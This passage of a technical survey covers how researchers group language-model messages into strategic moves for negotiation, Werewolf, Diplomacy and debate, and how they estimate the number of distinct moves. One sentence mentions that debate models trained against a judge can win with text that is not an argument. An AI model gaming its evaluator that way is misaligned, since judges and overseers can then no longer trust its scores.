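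Negating a sentence can even raise its similarity to another. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about a grant programme are identical except that one adds the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding methods learn a word's meaning from the words around it, which makes these methods insensitive to negation and opposites.

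Embedding models also have trouble with numbers, including prices. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), thirteen embedding models averaged 54% accuracy on a test of numerical details where guessing would score 50%, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. An offer of 1,999 could therefore be closer to 1,099 than to 2,000 in the embedding.

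Training can reduce these errors. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on sets of three answers to the same question, moving the two correct answers closer together and the wrong one away. The average similarity of answers with a changed fact fell from 0.91 to 0.45, while that of full and bare answers rose from 0.36 to 0.57. But the training labels came from comparing each answer with a reference answer, which a negotiation doesn't have, so a similar encoder for bargaining would need another source of labels.

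### How a threshold or a chosen k fixes the count

The researcher must also decide how similar two messages must be to share a class. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, set the threshold at 0.75 after native speakers judged the results. Hoche and colleagues used 0.5 with their trained encoder. When they tried values from 0.3 to 0.7, detection of wrong answers kept improving up to 0.7, so a stricter threshold might have worked better.

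To see what the threshold does to the count, take six replies to the seller who asked for 90:

- A: "I can't go above 80."
- B: "80 is my limit."
- C: "I can go above 80."
- D: "I can't go above 70."
- E: "80, and I'll pay today."
- F: "What condition is it in?"

Only A and B are paraphrases, so these messages make up five moves by meaning. Suppose an embedding model gives a similarity of 0.95 for A and C, 0.92 for A and D, 0.80 for A and B, and 0.72 for B and E, with all other pairs below 0.70. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern of errors described above. The results below assume that any two messages with a similarity at or above the threshold share a class.

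| Threshold | Classes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| 0.94 | AC, B, D, E, F | 5 |
| 0.90 | ACD, B, E, F | 4 |
| 0.75 | ABCD, E, F | 3 |
| 0.70 | ABCDE, F | 2 |

A threshold of 0.94 gives the right number of classes, but it merges "can't" with "can" and separates the two paraphrases. No threshold gives the right classes, because the paraphrases are less similar to each other than the opposites are.

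The k-means algorithm works differently. The researcher chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each message to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its messages, and repeats these two steps until the classes stop changing. The aim is to make the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the vector of message i and μᵢ is the centre of its class. The smallest possible total never rises as k increases, and it reaches 0 once every distinct vector has its own centre. A close fit is therefore no evidence for a particular k. For the six messages above, choosing k = 3 produces three classes and choosing k = 4 produces four. The number of classes is an input to k-means, so it can't be reported as a finding about the game.

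When a new reply matches no existing class, a program that uses entailment or a threshold can create a new class for it. K-means assigns every reply to its nearest centre, so "Pay up or I'll call your boss" would join an existing class even if nobody had made a threat before.

### A language model as judge

A researcher can also ask a general-purpose language model whether two messages are equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question and two answers and asked whether one answer entailed the other. For sentence-length answers, they chose GPT-3.5 over DeBERTa because its labels agreed well with those of human raters. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses a single prompt to have the model assign every answer to a numbered class. This prevents the model from judging A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A different from C.

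The judge's instructions largely determine what counts as a move. Under the prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, the judge must ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" is grouped with "Paris is the capital of France". But in a negotiation, "I guess 80 is my limit" invites the seller to push for more. Under the prompt in *VISTA*, the judge must ignore differences in detail, which could group "80" with "80 including delivery". In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the judge must decide whether the second response would give a reader substantially new information. A repeated threat gives little new information, but the repetition may show that the speaker means it.

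The researcher also chooses the judging model, how much context to give it, and whether it compares sentences in pairs or as a whole list. Some verdicts changed when the question was repeated or reworded, so a single set of answers may not be reproducible.

A trained classifier takes less compute to run than a large judge model. The classifier in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* was correct on 89% of 200 held-out examples. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar classifier, trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs for NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. Such a classifier reflects its annotators' idea of a meaningful difference, which may not be the one that matters in a game.

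### Latent Space Policy Optimization

Xu and colleagues built a complete Werewolf player that groups speeches by their embeddings. Votes and night actions already come from short lists, so only the speeches need grouping. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization, sorts speeches into a few classes, solves the resulting smaller game, and trains the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to speak in line with the solution. It then forms new classes from the trained model's speeches. The game is the seven-player version described earlier, with the guardian called the Doctor.

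In each iteration, the model plays 1,000 games against itself, writing three candidate speeches per turn and delivering one at random. An OpenAI embedding model turns each speech into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and k-means groups the speeches separately for each role. Xu and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand, starting at three for the Werewolves and two for every other role, and added one per iteration, reaching five and four by the third.

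The classes also changed in content. At first, some Werewolves hid their role, some claimed to be the Seer or the Doctor, and some accidentally revealed themselves. Later, the accidental confessions disappeared, and new classes included invented Seer results and defences of the other Werewolf. Xu and colleagues describe this as the agent covering a growing number of strategies. The new tactics are evidence of learning, but the growth in the number of classes is not, because the researchers added one each time.

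Five classes are also too few for each possible target of an accusation to have its own. Accusing player 2 and accusing player 3 may therefore count as the same move, although they direct votes at different people.

To solve the smaller game, the researchers used a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR repeatedly simulates play and keeps a running total, called regret, for each move at each information set. The regret shows how much more the move would have earned than the policy in use, weighted by the chance that the other players' moves and random events lead to that situation. The next policy plays move a with probability

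σ(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(a′),

where R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all available moves. If a Seer's regrets are −4 for staying silent, 2 for revealing its role and 6 for accusing someone, the next policy never stays silent, reveals its role a quarter of the time and accuses three quarters of the time. If no regret is positive, all moves get the same probability.

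Deep CFR replaces the table of regrets with a neural network that estimates them from a description of the situation. Xu and colleagues also limited the search to a few moves ahead and used the current policies to play out the rest of each game. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of CFR's policies approaches a Nash equilibrium, but that guarantee doesn't cover this version of Werewolf, which has seven players and rewards individual players for surviving and voting correctly.

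The last step is Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The responses here are candidate speeches ranked by the regret of their class. (The paper describes the speech with lower regret as preferred, but under its formula the better move has the higher regret, so this may be a mistake.) Speeches in the same class have the same regret, so the ranking can't show which of them works better. With only two classes, at least two of the three candidates are always in the same class.

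Each version of the agent then played 100 games per side against the final version, with these win rates:

| Iteration | As Werewolves | As the village |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.23 ± 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |

The agent improved on both sides, though the ranges for the first and third iterations overlap. In the last row the agent plays itself, so the two win rates average 0.50, as they would for any agent.

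Four other agents each played against the final version and were also compared with its overall score of 0.50 ± 0.11. One chose from 13 hand-written actions, such as targeting a particular player or claiming to be the Seer. It scored 0.44 ± 0.05 overall, so the ranges overlap. Besides having a different list of moves, this agent learned by reinforcement learning and relied on prompts to turn each action into speech, with no preference training of the language model.

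None of these opponents had trained to find the final agent's weaknesses, so the win rates put no upper bound on what an opponent trained that way could gain. Xu and colleagues warn that a player who has mastered a limited set of moves may be easy to exploit with a message outside that set. Their results also don't isolate the value of the grouping. Removing the fine-tuning from the first iteration lowered the win rate from 0.70 to 0.63 as Werewolves and from 0.30 to 0.25 as the village, again with overlapping ranges. A test of the grouping would change k or assign speeches to classes at random.

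### Checking a grouping against human judgement

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), McCabe, Melamed and colleagues compared several groupings of answers with one person's manual grouping by meaning. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". The table covers questions where the person found at least two classes. The distance in the last two rows is the maximum at which two embeddings count as neighbours, so a larger value merges more answers.

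| Method | Agreement on pairs | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by a language model | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, judged by a small trained model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Agreement on pairs is the share of answer pairs that the program and the person both put together or both kept apart. Shared information (normalized mutual information) is 1 if the two groupings are identical and 0 if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Researchers should report both, because agreement on pairs can be high even when the program's grouping is useless. If the person put two thirds of pairs together, a program that puts every answer in one class scores 0.67 on pairs but 0 on shared information.

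A program that judges pairs of sentences accurately can still miscount the classes. Suppose ten replies are all paraphrases of one another, and the program compares each of the other nine with the first. If it wrongly rejects 7% of paraphrases and its errors are independent, it finds more than one class with probability 1 − 0.93⁹, or about 48%. In games, the human labels may also be unreliable, as they were for the reworded Werewolf messages.

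### Checking stability and payoffs

To test stability, a researcher can draw a new sample of replies, shuffle their order, restart k-means from different centres, and check whether the same messages end up together. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), which groups answers in order by a similarity threshold, reports that changing the embedding model made little difference to performance. The classes may still have changed, because the method only has to pick a good final answer. A stable grouping can also be wrong, since k-means with k = 1 always puts every message in the same class.

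The test closest to the definition of a strategic move compares payoffs within a class. A researcher can replay saved games, as in the Werewolf experiment on rewording, but insert different messages from the same class. The researcher then plays each version to the end many times against the same opponents. If the messages are interchangeable against those opponents, their average payoffs should differ only by chance.

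Messages in the same class can have quite different win rates by chance. Suppose five messages from one class win 44%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 56% of 100 games each. The standard deviation of the five results is about 4.5 points, and chance alone would produce about 5, so the 12-point gap between the best and the worst could be due to chance. Detecting a real difference between win rates of 50% and 55% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,600 games per message. Because this takes so many games, it makes sense to start with classes that mix opposite statements or different prices, where embeddings are most likely to have gone wrong.

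## Grouping sentences by what they do or argue

"80 is my limit" and "80 is my limit, I'm a student" both offer 80 in a negotiation, although the entailment test separates them. A researcher who wants a shorter list of moves can group messages by what they do in the game, such as making an offer or asking a question, or by the argument they make. Both methods merge sentences with different meanings.

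### Dialogue acts

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built a bargaining program that plans in dialogue acts. An act consists of an intent and its details, so "I am willing to pay $15" becomes propose(price=15). The researchers paid people to haggle over 1,402 items from the classified-ads site Craigslist and trained the program on the resulting 6,682 conversations.

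One of the program's three parts is a parser that uses hand-written rules to turn each message into an act. The first price anyone mentions is a proposal, a new price after that is a counter-offer, and a message that starts with "what" or "do" is an inquiry. If several rules match, the parser uses the one highest on its list. "I can't go above $80" contains both a price and "n't", which the rules treat as a sign of disagreement, so its label depends on the order of the rules. "$80 is my limit" contains a price but no sign of disagreement, so the two paraphrases could end up as different acts.

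A small neural network called the manager then uses the acts so far, but not the words, to choose the next act. Finally, a generator finds a message, such as "How about [price]?", that a human used to perform the chosen act in a similar context, and fills in the price.

The system has fewer than 10 intents but more possible moves, because acts also include prices. The manager rescales prices so that a player's target is 1 and its limit is 0, then rounds them to two decimal places. For a buyer who hopes to pay $192 for a television listed at $275, each step is 83 cents, and there are 101 possible prices from the target to the listing price. "Propose" therefore counts as one move if prices are ignored, and as at least 101 if each price is a separate move.

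Other details are lost completely. In one conversation about the television, the seller asks for $245 and offers free delivery, and the buyer replies with $225 including delivery. The acts are counter(245) and counter(225), which leave out delivery even though it is worth something to both sides. He and colleagues accepted this loss because the generator still reads the whole conversation.

They then used reinforcement learning to train some versions that chose acts and others that chose words, rewarding profit, fairness or long conversations. The word-based versions repeated themselves. Three sentences made up 81.6% of the messages from the version trained for profit, and all of those from the other two. People rated the behaviour of the word-based version trained for profit 1.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.8 for its act-based counterpart.

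The act-based version had learned to name a price and stick to it. Its simulated training partner usually gave in after a few turns, but people got annoyed, and only 22% of their conversations with it ended in a deal. Planning in acts kept the program's language from degrading, but the program still learned a strategy that worked mainly on the partner it trained against.

### Classes learned from what happens next

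Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, did without hand-written rules. In their game, two players divide some books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and earn nothing unless they choose compatible splits. A neural network assigns each message xₜ to one of 50 classes, zₜ. It must then predict two things from the classes so far, without the words: the next message, and the split that the players would agree on if the conversation stopped there. Training minimizes

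Σₜ [ −log p(xₜ₊₁ | z₀…zₜ) + D( p(aₜ | z₀…zₜ) ‖ π(aₜ | x₀…xₜ) ) ],

where aₜ is the split and all the probabilities also depend on which items are available. The first term is large if the classes made the actual next message look unlikely. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the splits predicted from the classes with those that another model, π, predicts from the full text. Nothing in this formula rewards a class for recording the wording of its own message.

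The learned classes can group sentences that describe the same deal from opposite sides. With two books, one hat and two balls available, one class produced both "i can give you the hat and 1 ball" and "i would like the books and a ball". An entailment test could match these only if it were also given the list of available items. A version without the separate training stage had a class that mixed demands for the hat with offers to give it away.

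Against a word-by-word model, the full system averaged 6.75 points out of 10, compared with 5.33 for the word-by-word model playing itself. The version without the separate training stage averaged only 4.68 against the same opponent, so the classes helped only when they were learned in that stage.

Yarats and Lewis also let the program test several candidate messages by simulating the rest of the conversation. Against an opponent that didn't plan ahead, it scored an average of 7.81 when the candidates only had to be different strings, and 8.41 when they came from different classes. Some of the different strings were probably the same move, so testing them all wasted part of the search.

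This method comes closer to strategic equivalence than grouping by meaning, because it groups messages by their consequences. But it learned those consequences from conversations between people, so players who reacted differently would produce different classes. It may also separate two messages with the same payoff if people tend to answer them in different words. The researchers also chose the number of classes, 50, just as a user of k-means chooses k.

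### Cicero's intents

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a player that represents each message by its intent. The intent is the set of orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give, on this turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more.

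The training data contained 12.9 million messages, so the researchers had a model label each one with the orders it predicted from the conversation up to that point. Players lie and change their plans, so the orders they actually gave would have been poor labels. The researchers therefore trained the labelling model on turns where the players seemed honest. Before each prediction, they added an invented message of agreement to the end of the conversation. On a small test set, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

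During a game, a planning program chose Cicero's orders and a language model wrote messages to fit them. Experts judged messages written for 126 situations. When the model was given intents, 93% of its messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when it was given only the board and the conversation. In 40 online games against people, Cicero's average score was 25.8% and its opponents' was 12.4%.

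One message can have several intents, so intents don't sort messages into separate classes. In one example, Cicero, playing England, asks Russia whether it would mind an English army in Norway. The message is the same under two plans, one of which includes a hostile move against Russia. Counting intents therefore means counting plans rather than messages.

Intents also leave out much of what players do with language. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave Cicero little control over asking questions, explaining its actions or choosing when to reveal information. They considered adding tone and third parties' orders to the intents, but richer intents were harder to label and for the planner to choose between.

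### What came after these systems

All three systems are now historical, but some newer ones still separate strategy from wording. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, a simulator sets the opponent's action, price, sentiment and strategic cue. A language model then writes the message and is told to repeat the exact price and add no new information. In Bergemann and colleagues' haggling game, players make offers through separate commands, so a program can compute how quickly each side concedes without interpreting any text.

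*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead trains a single model to both make the strategic decisions and write the messages. It argues that handing the bidding to an outside program takes those decisions away from the model. A single model trained to do both has no built-in list of acts, so counting its moves requires labelling its messages afterwards. According to *BEDA* (2025), research in general has moved in the same direction, from early work on classifying dialogue acts to later work on generating them.

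Researchers have also tried other labels for Diplomacy messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) translates messages into promised orders and compares these with the orders the players gave, which distinguishes an honest promise from a lie with the same wording. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) gives each statement four yes-or-no labels for whether it discusses game moves, discusses other players, reasons about a move or builds rapport. A statement can do several of these at once, so there are up to 16 combinations.

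### Splitting speeches into arguments

Dialogue acts are less useful in a debate because speakers make a claim and give reasons for it in almost every speech. Researchers can instead match each speech to key points, short summaries of arguments that several speakers may make. In a debate on school uniforms, the key point "uniforms cost too much" could cover both a complaint about the price of blazers and a story about a family in debt.

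Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe two ways of finding key points. Some programs write a list of key points and match each argument to the one that fits best. Others group the arguments first, often with the embedding methods described earlier, and then summarize each group. The second type can leave out groups below a minimum size, so an argument that only one debater made may go uncounted, even if it won the debate.

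Altemeyer and colleagues score a list of key points by its coverage and redundancy. Suppose a debate has four key points and a program lists six, but three of the six repeat others and one of the debate's four is missing. Coverage is 3/4 and redundancy is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The program's count of six is too high, even though it missed a key point. When four experts scored lists of this kind, their scores correlated on average at 0.70 for coverage and 0.72 for redundancy, so people also disagree about how many different points a list makes.

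Real speeches often make several points. *ARGCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) collects 12,262 arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. These averaged 2.80 key points each, compared with 0.76 in an older collection made up mostly of single sentences. If a speech can make one or more of four key points, there are 15 possible speeches, compared with four if each speech makes only one point.

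Language models extracted and matched the key points in this collection, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 arguments. One judged that 82% of the assigned key points belonged to the argument, and the other judged that 92% did. In a separate check, one found that the model had missed at least one key point in 16% of arguments and the other found this in 17%, although they often disagreed about which ones. An older extraction method scored 62 out of 100 for similarity to the reference key points on single sentences, but only 49 on these long arguments.

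*Conch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracts clash points, the fundamental disagreements between the two sides, from formal debates. Under each clash point it lists narrower disagreements and each side's view. It also splits the speeches into short blocks and links the blocks about one disagreement into a path, which shows how the sides answered each other. Experts judged that about 93% of the clash points and disagreements assigned to blocks were correct. But the test covered only three debates, and the figure doesn't count clash points or disagreements that the program missed.

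### Twelve speeches and four arguments

Suppose two debaters give six speeches each on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The side in favour, which speaks first, argues that the ban would reduce pollution (A) and that shoppers would come by bus (C). The side against argues that shops would lose customers (B) and that some people can't walk far (D).

| Speech | Argument | Evidence | Answers |
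|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | air readings | – |
| 2 | B | survey of shopkeepers | – |
| 3 | C | till receipts | B |
| 4 | B | survey of shopkeepers | C |
| 5 | A | hospital records | B |
| 6 | D | a resident's letter | A |
| 7 | A | air readings | D |
| 8 | D | a resident's letter | A |
| 9 | C | till receipts | B |
| 10 | B | a bakery that closed | C |
| 11 | C | bus passenger numbers | B |
| 12 | D | a resident's letter | C |

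Grouping the 12 speeches by argument alone gives four moves. If the same argument with different evidence counts as a different move, there are seven, because arguments A, B and C each appear with two kinds of evidence. If the researcher ignores evidence but records which argument each speech answers, there are eight. Separating the first use of an argument from later uses, which is a minimal way to record order, also gives eight.

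| What distinguishes two moves | Number of moves |
|---|---|
| Argument | 4 |
| Argument and evidence | 7 |
| Argument and the argument it answers | 8 |
| Argument and whether it is new or repeated | 8 |
| Argument, evidence and the argument it answers | 10 |
| All of these | 12 |

If the grouping includes every detail, no two speeches are the same move, so the grouping doesn't reduce the count. The right row depends on what affects the verdict. For example, if the judge ignores repetition, the grouping doesn't need to distinguish new arguments from repeated ones.

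We can also draw the debate as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow from each argument to the ones it answers. This graph has four points and six arrows. It shows that B and C answer each other, but not who spoke last. Speech 12 comes last, so the side in favour cannot reply to it. If the same speech had come earlier, the graph could have been identical and the verdict different. A sequence preserves the order, but there are far more possible sequences than graphs.

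### How far model-written arguments converge

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments that people and language models make about the same questions. They collected 1,039 short human-written essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) wrote another 23,381 essays.

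A language model extracted each essay's main argument, then labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and the model's match decisions agreed with each researcher's on 93% of them.

Kim and colleagues then measured how many arguments were unique. Larger groups contain more chances for a match, so they calculated the share of arguments that would have no match in a random sample of m:

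Uₘ = (1/N) Σᵢ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1).

Here N is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If nine people write essays and two of them make the same argument, each of those two has dᵢ = 1. If one of the two is in a random sample of five, the chance that the other is not is C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5.

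In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, but only 3.4% of the models' were. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without pursuing sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did. In the longer essays, 78.6% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'. Among newspaper essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the humans' supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

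The 3.4% figure uses one representative argument per model, chosen from several essays, so it measures how similar the models' typical answers are and leaves out rarer arguments. The unique rate also doesn't determine the number of move classes. Five arguments could consist of four that match and one that doesn't, or of two matching pairs and one left over. The unique rate is 20% in both cases, but the first has two classes and the second has three.

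When Kim and colleagues asked the models for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. Each model still covered only 50% to 55% of the different arguments people had made. All five models together covered 73.9%, including almost every argument that several people shared but only about two thirds of those that only one person made.

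The models wrote these essays with no opponent and no reward for winning, so the essays show which arguments models use by default. A debater trained to win might find other arguments, but it might also have a reason to keep using the common ones, since all six automated evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested, including models trained on human preferences, tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones.

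### What argument labels leave out

Kim and colleagues also compared human and model essays with equivalent main arguments. Five of the six evaluators preferred the model's essay in 89% to 100% of the debates, so something besides the main argument affected their choices. The essays differed in their supporting reasons as well as their style, so style may not explain the whole preference. The main argument alone is therefore a poor definition of a move when one of these evaluators is the judge.

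Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared a formal record of debates with readers' opinions. They ran 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine language-model systems. A program labelled each sentence as one of six acts: claiming something, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding or retracting. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

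The nine systems took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first, and five of the top ten were students. Readers ranked that student 15th, and their favourite came 13th in the formal ranking. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite order.

Part of this gap may come from the formal rules. Each language model determined whether it had conceded, so one that never did could avoid losing however weak its case was. Readers also saw only excerpts, and the researchers didn't test whether the gap could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't establish how much the wording mattered, but it does show that a record of claims and concessions can be a poor guide to which debater readers will find more persuasive.

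Such a record omits emphasis and framing. In the debate about cars, a speech with one sentence on shops and ten on people who can't walk far makes the same two key points as one with the proportions reversed. "The ban would close 5% of shops" and "the ban would ruin forty families" could both match argument B, but a judge may react to them differently. Researchers who use instructions about tone and style as moves retain some of these differences.

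Argument labels also don't capture how hard a claim is to check. Kim and colleagues found that people more often supported their arguments with a specific case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models more often appealed to unnamed research. An opponent can look up what happened in the hurricane, but can't easily refute an unnamed study. Both kinds of support can match the same key point, so a debater who switches between them appears to have made the same move.

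Models trained against a judge without an opponent, as in the comparison run by Kenton and colleagues, can win with text that isn't an argument and so doesn't belong to any argument class.

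## Estimating the number of distinct moves from a sample

Suppose someone is selling a bicycle for 90, and a researcher has a language model write 20 opening messages as the buyer. Nine messages offer 70, five ask about the bicycle's condition, and three offer 60. One proposes a swap, one mentions a cheaper bicycle elsewhere, and one says the buyer has little money. Using a rule chosen beforehand, the researcher groups the messages into six move classes of sizes 9, 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1.

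Half of these classes appeared only once, so further messages would probably contain new ones. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live on an island from a limited number of sightings, and several of the methods below come from their work.

### The chance that the next message is new

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the probability that the next message will belong to a class that hasn't appeared yet:

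f₁ / n.

Here f₁ is the number of classes that appeared exactly once and n is the number of messages, so the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. This works because if we remove each message in turn, three of the 20 belong to a class that doesn't appear among the other 19, so about 15% of messages belong to classes that don't appear in a sample of this size.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a bound of 1/n on the average squared error of this estimate, where n is the number of messages. The bound holds for any number of classes. With 20 messages, the typical error could be as large as √(1/20), or about 22 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. With 1,000 messages, it is at most about 3 points.

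### How many classes are missing

The Good-Turing estimate implies that the six observed classes cover about 85% of what the model writes. McCabe and colleagues, who compared groupings of answers with a person's, also describe how to turn this coverage into a number of classes. If k is the number observed, the estimate is

kn / (n − f₁) = 6 × 20 / 17 ≈ 7.1.

This treats 85% of the messages as if it were 85% of the classes, which is right only if all classes are equally common. Classes that haven't appeared are usually rarer than those that have, so the true number is probably higher.

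The Chao1 estimate also uses f₂, the number of classes that appeared exactly twice. If many classes appeared once and few appeared twice, many others probably didn't appear at all. The bias-corrected version is

k + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 6 + (3 × 2) / 2 = 9.

The original version adds f₁²/(2f₂) to k, which is undefined here because no class appeared exactly twice.

*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, explains that the method doesn't require any assumption about how common the classes are. However, it gives only a lower bound on the number of classes, and the true number can be far higher. For example, two models might both offer 70 in 45% of their openings, ask about the condition in 25%, and offer 60 in 15%. One splits the remaining 15% equally among six other classes, for a total of 9, while the other splits it among 3,000, for a total of 3,003.

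In 20 messages, each model would produce about three from its rarer classes. Those three would all come from different classes 56% of the time for the smaller model and almost always for the larger one. The bicycle sample is therefore consistent with both models, and Chao1 estimates 9 classes from it whichever model produced it.

It is easier to predict how many new classes a few more messages would bring. For another t × n messages, the Good-Toulmin estimate is

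tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ − t⁴f₄ + …

where f₃ is the number of classes that appeared three times, and so on. For ten more messages (t = 0.5), it predicts 1.7 new classes. For 40 more (t = 2), it predicts 558, which is impossible because 40 messages can't contain more than 40 new classes. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) explains that the estimate works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that. This sample is so small that even the prediction for 20 more messages is doubtful. It is six new classes, twice as many as a constant 15% chance per message would produce.

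All these estimates depend heavily on the number of classes with one message, and grouping errors often create such classes. If a program wrongly puts one of the nine offers of 70 in its own class because it is worded differently, the class sizes become 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and Chao1 rises from 9 to 13.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups language-model output on several tasks by shared words, then applies the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimators. Almost every further item was new under a strict grouping rule that kept near-paraphrases apart. With a looser rule, the same data gave Chao1 estimates from about 191 classes on one task to about 550 on another.

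### Hill numbers

In a plain count, a class that the model used once matters as much as one it used nine times. An effective number gives more weight to common classes. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, describe a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers. If pᵢ is the share of messages in class i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

At order 0, this is the plain count, 6. As q approaches 1, it approaches the exponential of the entropy,

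exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) = exp(1.44) ≈ 4.2,

so the buyer's openings are as unpredictable as a fair choice among 4.2 classes. At order 2, it is the inverse Simpson index,

1 / Σ pᵢ² = 1 / 0.295 ≈ 3.4.

The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two random draws from the sample, with replacement, belong to the same class. At infinite order, only the most common class matters, and the result is 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2.

The next table applies each method to the 20 messages, first as grouped and then with one paraphrase wrongly split off.

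| Estimate | What it measures | As grouped | One wrong split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed count | Classes in this sample | 6 | 7 |
| Good-Turing size | Classes in total, if all are equally common | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| Chao1 | Minimum number of classes to expect | 9 | 13 |
| Exponential of entropy | How unpredictable the choice of class is | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Inverse Simpson | How rarely two messages share a class | 3.4 | 3.9 |

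Effective numbers can be easier to estimate because they depend less on rare classes. The two imaginary models have these true values:

| | 9 classes | 3,003 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of entropy | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Inverse Simpson | 3.4 | 3.5 |

A small sample can therefore give a good estimate of the inverse Simpson index even when it gives a very poor estimate of the number of classes. But the index is stable only because the 3,000 rare classes barely affect it, and one of those classes could contain the buyer's best opening.

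### The Vendi score

Hill numbers treat any two classes as completely different, although an offer of 70 is more like an offer of 60 than like a proposed swap. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, allows for degrees of similarity and doesn't need classes at all. The researcher fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair of messages, from 0 to 1, where each message has similarity 1 to itself. The score is

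exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix stretches some vector without changing the vector's direction. The eigenvalues of K/n add up to 1, so the formula can treat them like the shares of classes.

If similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are the class shares. With the messages sorted by class, K has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the block for the nine offers of 70 by a vector of nine ones gives a vector of nine nines, so 9 is an eigenvalue. The block's other eight eigenvalues are 0 because its rows are identical. Dividing by n = 20 gives 9/20, the share of that class. The other classes likewise give 5/20, 3/20 and three values of 1/20, so the Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, 4.2. Pasarkar and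 Dieng proved this in general and used it to define a Vendi score for every order q.

With similarities from an embedding model, the score needs no threshold, but the model's errors still affect it. For two messages with similarity s, the normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At the average similarities that Hoche and colleagues measured, a contradictory pair (similarity 0.91) would count as 1.2 moves and an equivalent pair (0.36) as 1.9.

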